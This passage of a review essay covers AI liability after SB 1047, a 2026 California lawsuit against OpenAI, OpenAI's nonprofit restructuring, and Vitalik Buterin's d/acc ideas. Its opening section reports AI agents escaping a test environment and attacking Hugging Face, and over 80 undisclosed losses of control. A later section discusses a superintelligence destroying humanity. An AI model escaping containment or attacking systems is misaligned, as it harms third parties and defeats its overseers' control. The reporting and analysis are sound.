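Calvin also said that even without new legislation, companies had a duty to take reasonable care, and that someone harmed in an AI catastrophe could probably sue for negligence. A software licence can't change this, because a user who accepts it gives up only their own right to sue. He saw SB 1047 partly as a reminder to companies of this duty.

California tested a version of this idea on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. In July, agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, and doing so in a flawed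 environment without proper oversight. It adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

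The suit is good evidence that a state can go to court over AI without a special AI statute. It is weaker evidence for Calvin's point about negligence, because its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A suit Florida brought in June 2026 is closer to his point. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence and strict liability among the state's claims, but these concern harm to ChatGPT's users and a mass shooting, not the kind of catastrophe SB 1047 addressed.

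Existing law also gives the state less information than SB 1047 would have. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80 losses of control during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have given OpenAI three days to report any incident that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, and an auditor would have checked its safeguards every year.

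The penalties differ too. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that each of the two defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, though the court might count violations very differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. SB 1047 would have allowed at least $10 million for a first violation involving a covered model.

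However, the attack fell far short of critical harm. It also happened during testing, when the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied. The duties on security, safety planning and reasonable care, which began before training, would have been more relevant. SB 1047 might therefore have exposed the problem earlier, but it would not automatically have stopped the tests.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit was worth

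OpenAI's nonprofit already had a legal duty to its charitable purpose, and it controlled the company. In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may legally weigh the public good alongside profit. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that being allowed to consider the public good is very different from being legally bound to serve it. Investors who had just put in $6.6 billion could demand their money back if OpenAI did not complete the change within two years.

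Everyone agreed that OpenAI owed the nonprofit compensation, but the amount was very hard to work out. Chan Loui had heard figures from $37 billion to $80 billion. The higher figure was about half of OpenAI's valuation at the time. The nonprofit was entitled only to profits above the investors' caps. Microsoft's cap alone was $1 trillion, a hundred times its investment, and other investors had claims as well.

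Wiblin showed that the nonprofit's claim might still be valuable if OpenAI had even a small chance of making enormous profits. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing. But if OpenAI had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $990 billion, which is 1% of the $99 trillion left after investors took the first trillion.

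The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of making $100 trillion is 0.1%, the claim is worth $99 billion, and the range Chan Loui had heard corresponds to a chance of about 0.04% to 0.08%. She saw a clue in the investors' wish to remove the caps, which would be pointless if they never expected their returns to reach those caps.

Buyers often pay 20% to 40% extra for a controlling stake, and Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed it should also receive such a premium. But she doubted that any payment could make up for losing control, because the nonprofit mattered for its ability to direct the work at a company that might build AGI. Without that control, it would be one more foundation making grants, and Wiblin said foundations in this field struggled to spend more than a few billion dollars well.

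She also gave the argument for selling. If investors refused to put in more money while the nonprofit was in charge, the nonprofit might end up controlling a company that had fallen behind. Wiblin wondered whether OpenAI could really find no one else willing to invest for a hundredfold return.

Wiblin was especially worried that the nonprofit would be paid only in shares. Owners of shares in a private company often can't sell them freely, so the nonprofit might not be able to fund any work to make AGI safe until AGI had already arrived. He suggested giving the nonprofit a right to sell about 10% a year. Chan Loui expected a mixture of cash and shares, because OpenAI was short of cash, and she wanted some of the shares to carry voting rights.

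Chan Loui looked to the attorneys general of Delaware and California because the nonprofit was in a weak position to bargain. It had reported only about $19 million in assets, its directors were part-time, and Altman, who sat on its board, now wanted equity in the company. Delaware oversees how the nonprofit is governed, while California protects charitable assets and had to receive notice of the deal. Chan Loui's colleague Jill Horwitz had found that when nonprofit health organisations became businesses, some of the resulting foundations should have received much more. Chan Loui expected a settlement with the states. If the matter went to court, she thought judges might raise the price but would not make OpenAI keep its structure.

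### How the restructuring ended

Wiblin had suggested imagining an auction to estimate what control was worth. In February 2025 a group of investors and Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer, but it was well above the figures Chan Loui had heard.

In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. This was more than Chan Loui had expected from a court. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, removing the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and other investors and staff received the rest.

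The foundation therefore gave up part of an enormous possible gain for a share of smaller ones. If investors' caps came to $1 trillion and the company were worth $200 billion, the foundation would get nothing under the old terms and $52 billion under the new ones. It would get more under the old terms only if the company were worth more than about $1.35 trillion, ignoring the right to extra shares. In Wiblin's $100 trillion case, it would get $26 trillion instead of $99 trillion.

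The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security. It also announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and protecting society from AI's risks, although most of its wealth was still in shares. Its control is less independent than it looks because nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed.

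Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had funded. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case continued, and in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The attorneys general had more effect, as Chan Loui had expected. But in November 2026 Bonta, whose office had negotiated the new terms, named both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, accusing them of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

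## Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive technology

Ten days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, an essay that treated the affair as a warning. In his view, OpenAI's structure had put in charge a few unaccountable people who acted on secret information and wouldn't explain themselves. He saw the same flaw in many other plans to save the world, which involved giving a small group enormous power and hoping it would use that power wisely.

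According to Fortune (2023), Buterin wrote the roughly 10,000-word essay in response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen. People in the technology industry were then dividing into supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), who wanted technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible, and opponents, who wanted to slow AI down. Wiblin told Buterin that both sides had praised the essay. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, also welcomed it for bringing together ideas that many people see as opposed.

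### Rogue AI and world dictatorship

Buterin's first fear was that AI would kill everyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference from humans, so a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) might destroy us while pursuing a goal that had nothing to do with us. He admitted this was speculative, but thought the argument had survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

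He also feared that whatever body people set up to prevent this would become a world dictatorship. Dictators have always needed many people to watch the population and fight for them, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of that work. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities already let some protests go ahead, then identify the participants by facial recognition and arrest them days or weeks later.

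Buterin thought a global pause on AI would require dangerous powers. A system just short of lethal superintelligence could be worth trillions of dollars, and a government might hope to use it to dominate the world. Whoever enforced the pause would therefore have to be strong enough to overrule the richest companies and the most powerful states. Other groups would then try to seize that power, for example to ban genetic engineering for higher intelligence. He said people who would trust their own government to enforce a pause should imagine a government chosen at random, which might be Russia's or China's.

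Wiblin suspected that trust in authority explained more of the disagreement about AI than any technical question. He trusted governments fairly readily, which he attributed to growing up in Australia. Buterin replied that he was from Russia. Buterin had also run nine small online polls asking whether people would rather give one group a ten-year lead in advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. Respondents preferred the delay in every poll, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. The voters were whoever happened to see the polls, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion.

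Buterin had doubts about a pause, but he still thought AI was risky. When Wiblin interviewed him in March 2024, four months before the episode came out, his p(doom) was 8% or 9%, down slightly from about 10% the year before. Wiblin's was similar, and he called it almost the most inconvenient figure to have. He would favour going faster if the risk were one in 10,000 and would want a drastic change of course if it were one in two, but at around 10% he found it unclear whether the benefits were worth the risk.

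Buterin had lowered his estimate mainly because AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before. He suggested that developers had made a one-time leap by spending far more on training, and that they might also have become more cautious. Wiblin doubted the first explanation, since a large company could afford to spend far more than GPT-4 was thought to have cost.

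He made this comparison by intuition, and it mainly persuaded him that disaster within five years was less likely than it had seemed. He still thought superintelligence might be five, 50 or 500 years away.

### Defence without a central authority

Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, preferably ones that work without a powerful organisation in charge.

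Buterin began his argument with geography. Switzerland's mountains helped protect it from invasion, even when Nazi-controlled territory surrounded it, and it developed an unusually free and decentralised government. He also cited the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers such as Britain with continental ones. A country protected by the sea can safely be open and interested in trade, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He hoped that technology could give everyone the kind of protection that mountains and rivers provide.

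The examples fit his theory but don't prove it. Britain's navy protected its freedoms at home and also helped it conquer other countries. Defence also protects bad governments, since a dictatorship is safer when nobody can invade it.

Buterin divided defensive technology into four kinds:

| Kind | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Satellite internet; local solar power and food production |
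| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Early detection, clean air, vaccines |
| Cyber | Attackers whom any reasonable person would recognise as such | Encryption, secure phones, software without bugs |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people disagree about who is at fault | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Buterin was wary of weapons, even for a good cause. Someone might start building them to help Ukraine and find a year later that they were being used in a very different war. He preferred technology that helps people survive, because he expected most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation.

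Nuclear weapons are hard to fit into the scheme. Buterin classed them as favouring attack, but a small country that has them may be harder to invade than Switzerland. He accepted that some technologies would be difficult to classify but still thought the principle was useful. That view is reasonable for air filters, but the principle gives much less guidance about weapons that protect a country by threatening to destroy another.

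### The pandemic example

Biology is where his case is strongest. He asked Wiblin to imagine that someone releases a virus that kills 45% of the people it infects, spreads through the air and takes a long time to cause symptoms. Each infected person passes it to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Today it would reach every major city before anyone knew how to respond. Buterin described what could happen instead:

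1. Laboratories find unusual genetic material in sewage, while volunteers and international bodies look for sudden reports of illness on social media. Buterin thought that good monitoring of public information might have revealed Covid a month earlier. If the tools are open to everyone, no government can hide an outbreak.
2. Filters or ultraviolet light clear the virus from indoor air in about a minute instead of an hour. This might cut the number of people each person infects from 18 to nine or fewer, without anyone changing their behaviour.
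3. Laboratories read the virus's genetic sequence and produce a matching vaccine within days. People spray it into their own noses, where it may stop transmission better than an injection. Eventually a machine in each village could make it.

Clean air alone would not stop such a virus. After three rounds of infection, one case would lead to 5,832 new ones at the original rate and 729 at the lower rate. That is an eightfold reduction, but the outbreak would still be growing quickly, so the vaccine would have to arrive very soon. Buterin thought governments could make great progress on measures like these for at most $5 billion, without forcing anyone to do anything. He was frustrated that interest had faded so soon after Covid.

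### How Community Notes works

Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections or context to other people's posts. Users vote on the notes, and an algorithm selects those that people with different views find helpful. If X simply published the most popular notes, a large political faction could win every time.

The algorithm estimates two numbers for each note, which Buterin calls helpfulness and polarity, and two for each user, friendliness and polarity. A friendly user tends to approve of everything. Polarity measures which side a note or user leans towards, and the algorithm works it out from voting patterns without anyone labelling the sides. Roughly speaking, it looks for the numbers that best fit this formula across all the votes:

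expected vote = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

Suppose two users have friendliness 0 and polarities of +1 and −1. A partisan note with helpfulness 0.1 and polarity +0.8 would score 0.9 with the first and −0.7 with the second. A factual correction with helpfulness 0.6 and polarity 0 would score 0.6 with both. The first user prefers the partisan note, but the algorithm picks the correction because it selects for helpfulness.

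Buterin read the highest-rated notes and thought the system worked as intended. One corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly figure for Covid deaths as a daily one. That note helped one side of a political argument, but people on the other side could check the number too.

Community Notes worked less well in wartime. During the early fighting in Gaza, some notes appeared a day after the false posts, when most readers had made up their minds. Some people also complained that Russian accounts were voting in large numbers to remove notes about Ukraine. Buterin suggested giving more weight to users whose early votes match the later consensus. He also wanted researchers to design voting systems that mathematically limit the damage an attacker can do with a given number of accounts.

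### Whether AI favours attack

Buterin was optimistic about computer security in the long run. If everyone had an AI that finds every bug, programmers could run it before attackers ever saw their code. Wiblin agreed that machines might defend themselves well against other machines, because anyone who finds a weakness in software can fix it. He worried more about people, since nobody can rewrite the human body to fix a weakness that an AI finds. Buterin answered that AI assistants could stand between people and the internet, and that clean air could protect people from many diseases at once. But he had no answer to attackers who went beyond biology to some kind of advanced nanotechnology.

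Wiblin also put to him an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai, that AI will probably speed up every branch of science and a single branch that strongly favours attack might be enough to cause catastrophe. Buterin replied that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but he didn't think warfare as a whole clearly favours attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. He was more worried about the transition, when attackers might get a new ability before defenders had caught up.

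Dai's objection is harder to answer, because a civilisation that recovered from cannons might not recover from an engineered plague. Buterin's environmental examples have the same weakness. Governments repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up city air after decades of damage, but an AI catastrophe might not leave anyone to make repairs. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents found ways in before the defenders had closed them, which also showed how rough the transition can be.

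### How one developer could pull ahead

Many opponents of central control hope that a large number of competing AIs will keep one another in check. Buterin liked the idea but doubted that such a balance would last. Ethereum's community had worked deliberately for years to stop any one program from dominating its network, and had brought the leading program's share down from over 70% to under 45%. Superintelligent AI would make a balance much harder to keep.

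The problem is that a lead can grow. The table compares two developers, one of which starts with twice the other's ability. In the first case, both double their ability every year. In the second, each developer's yearly growth rate is 25% multiplied by its current ability, so the one with more ability also improves faster.

| Year | Same growth rate: leader / follower | Ratio | Growth rises with ability: leader / follower | Ratio |
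|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 1 | 2.0 | 2 / 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 / 2 | 2.0 | 3 / 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8 / 4 | 2.0 | 5.25 / 1.64 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 16 / 8 | 2.0 | 12.14 / 2.31 | 5.2 |

The worst case for Buterin was a sudden breakthrough that let one developer find all the later ones before anyone else.

A lead that stays the same in months can become a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. A three-month lead is an advantage of about 19% if ability doubles every year, and 100% if it doubles every three months.

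### Merging with AI

Buterin thought that even if AI killed no one and no dictator took over, people might end up like pets, comfortable but with no say in the future. He therefore wanted people to become superintelligent themselves. They could start with tools that let a person and an AI work closely together, move on to devices that connect the brain to a computer, and perhaps eventually upload their minds. He wanted open-source developers to lead this work because he didn't want a large company to control hardware that reads people's thoughts.

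Wiblin called this a false hope because dangerous AI might arrive in five or ten years, well before the brain devices were ready. Even if the devices came in time, he thought the human part would only slow the machine down, as a bird would if engineers built an aeroplane around it. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, while intelligence depends on social and political skills that humans evolved over a very long time. He added that developers train AI on huge amounts of human writing, so in a sense they are already building the plane around the bird. He conceded that competition might eventually remove the human part.

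Wiblin also wasn't sure being looked after would be so bad, since he had enjoyed his childhood. Buterin pointed to people who become rich enough to retire but keep working. Wiblin thought such people were unusual and simply got more attention. Buterin's reply about intelligence explains why merging might help at first, but it doesn't solve the timing problem Wiblin raised.

### Regulation, SB 1047 and the "soft pause"

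Buterin was open to some regulation but wanted a clear exemption for models that run on ordinary consumer hardware, because these give people the main benefits of open models, such as privacy and protection from sudden changes to a service. He also saw merit in the British government's approach of learning to test models before writing strict rules. He thought a government that acted too early would turn people against later action. Like Joseph and Shulman, he was leaving the hardest decisions until the danger was clearer, but he admitted that nobody knew whether a clear warning would come.

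Buterin did not mention SB 1047 in the interview. Calvin later reported that Buterin thought the bill reasonable, and The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California’s AI Safety Bill* named him as a supporter. His support fits what he had told Wiblin, since the bill's cost threshold exempted small models. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the best open models below the threshold were also improving a lot each year. That is good for hobbyists, but it means an exemption based on size covers more capable models over time. Buterin had expected this, and said that a laptop would eventually be able to run a superintelligence.

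Buterin's *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) kept the central idea of d/acc but went further on slowing AI down. He proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution* reports that this could cut the world's computing power by up to 99% for one or two years. It also quotes him admitting that the first essay contained only "vague appeals" to avoid risky superintelligence.

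With a 99% cut in computing power, a training run that normally takes three months would take 25 years if it kept the same share of what remained. Such a cut is a much stronger measure than anything in SB 1047, and it addresses critics' objection that defensive technology would come too late if superintelligence was five years away. But someone would have to enforce the pause worldwide, so Buterin's own warning about powerful enforcers also applies.

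### What the money has produced

Buterin came to biological defence partly by accident. In 2021, during a cryptocurrency boom, he received a huge gift of Shiba Inu tokens, a currency that began as a joke. He gave a large share to an Indian Covid relief fund, expecting it to raise at most $25 million, but the fund sold the tokens for about $470 million. It spent over half on India's Covid response and medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, a programme that funds open-source work on vaccines, tests, masks, air cleaning and long Covid.

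The essay also inspired a startup programme. The London incubator Entrepreneur First offered people living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for cofounders and ideas for defensive technology, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024) discussed the idea in *d/acc closing panel*, at a one-day summit during Ethereum's developer conference in November 2024.

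Buterin's 2025 essay listed the first year's progress, including work on open-source vaccines, more interest in clean indoor air, and government ID that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. Much of this work had begun before d/acc had a name, so it is hard to know how much the idea added. Buterin had told Wiblin that when he praises something, people in the Ethereum community tend to change about 10% of what they do and relabel the other 90%.

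On 1 January 2026, Buterin called on Ethereum to become central infrastructure for a freer and more open internet (Roberts, 2026). He also argued that year that AI could revive democratic methods of voting and allocating money that had failed because people lacked the time and attention for them. In 2023, he had feared that AI would free dictators from the same limits.
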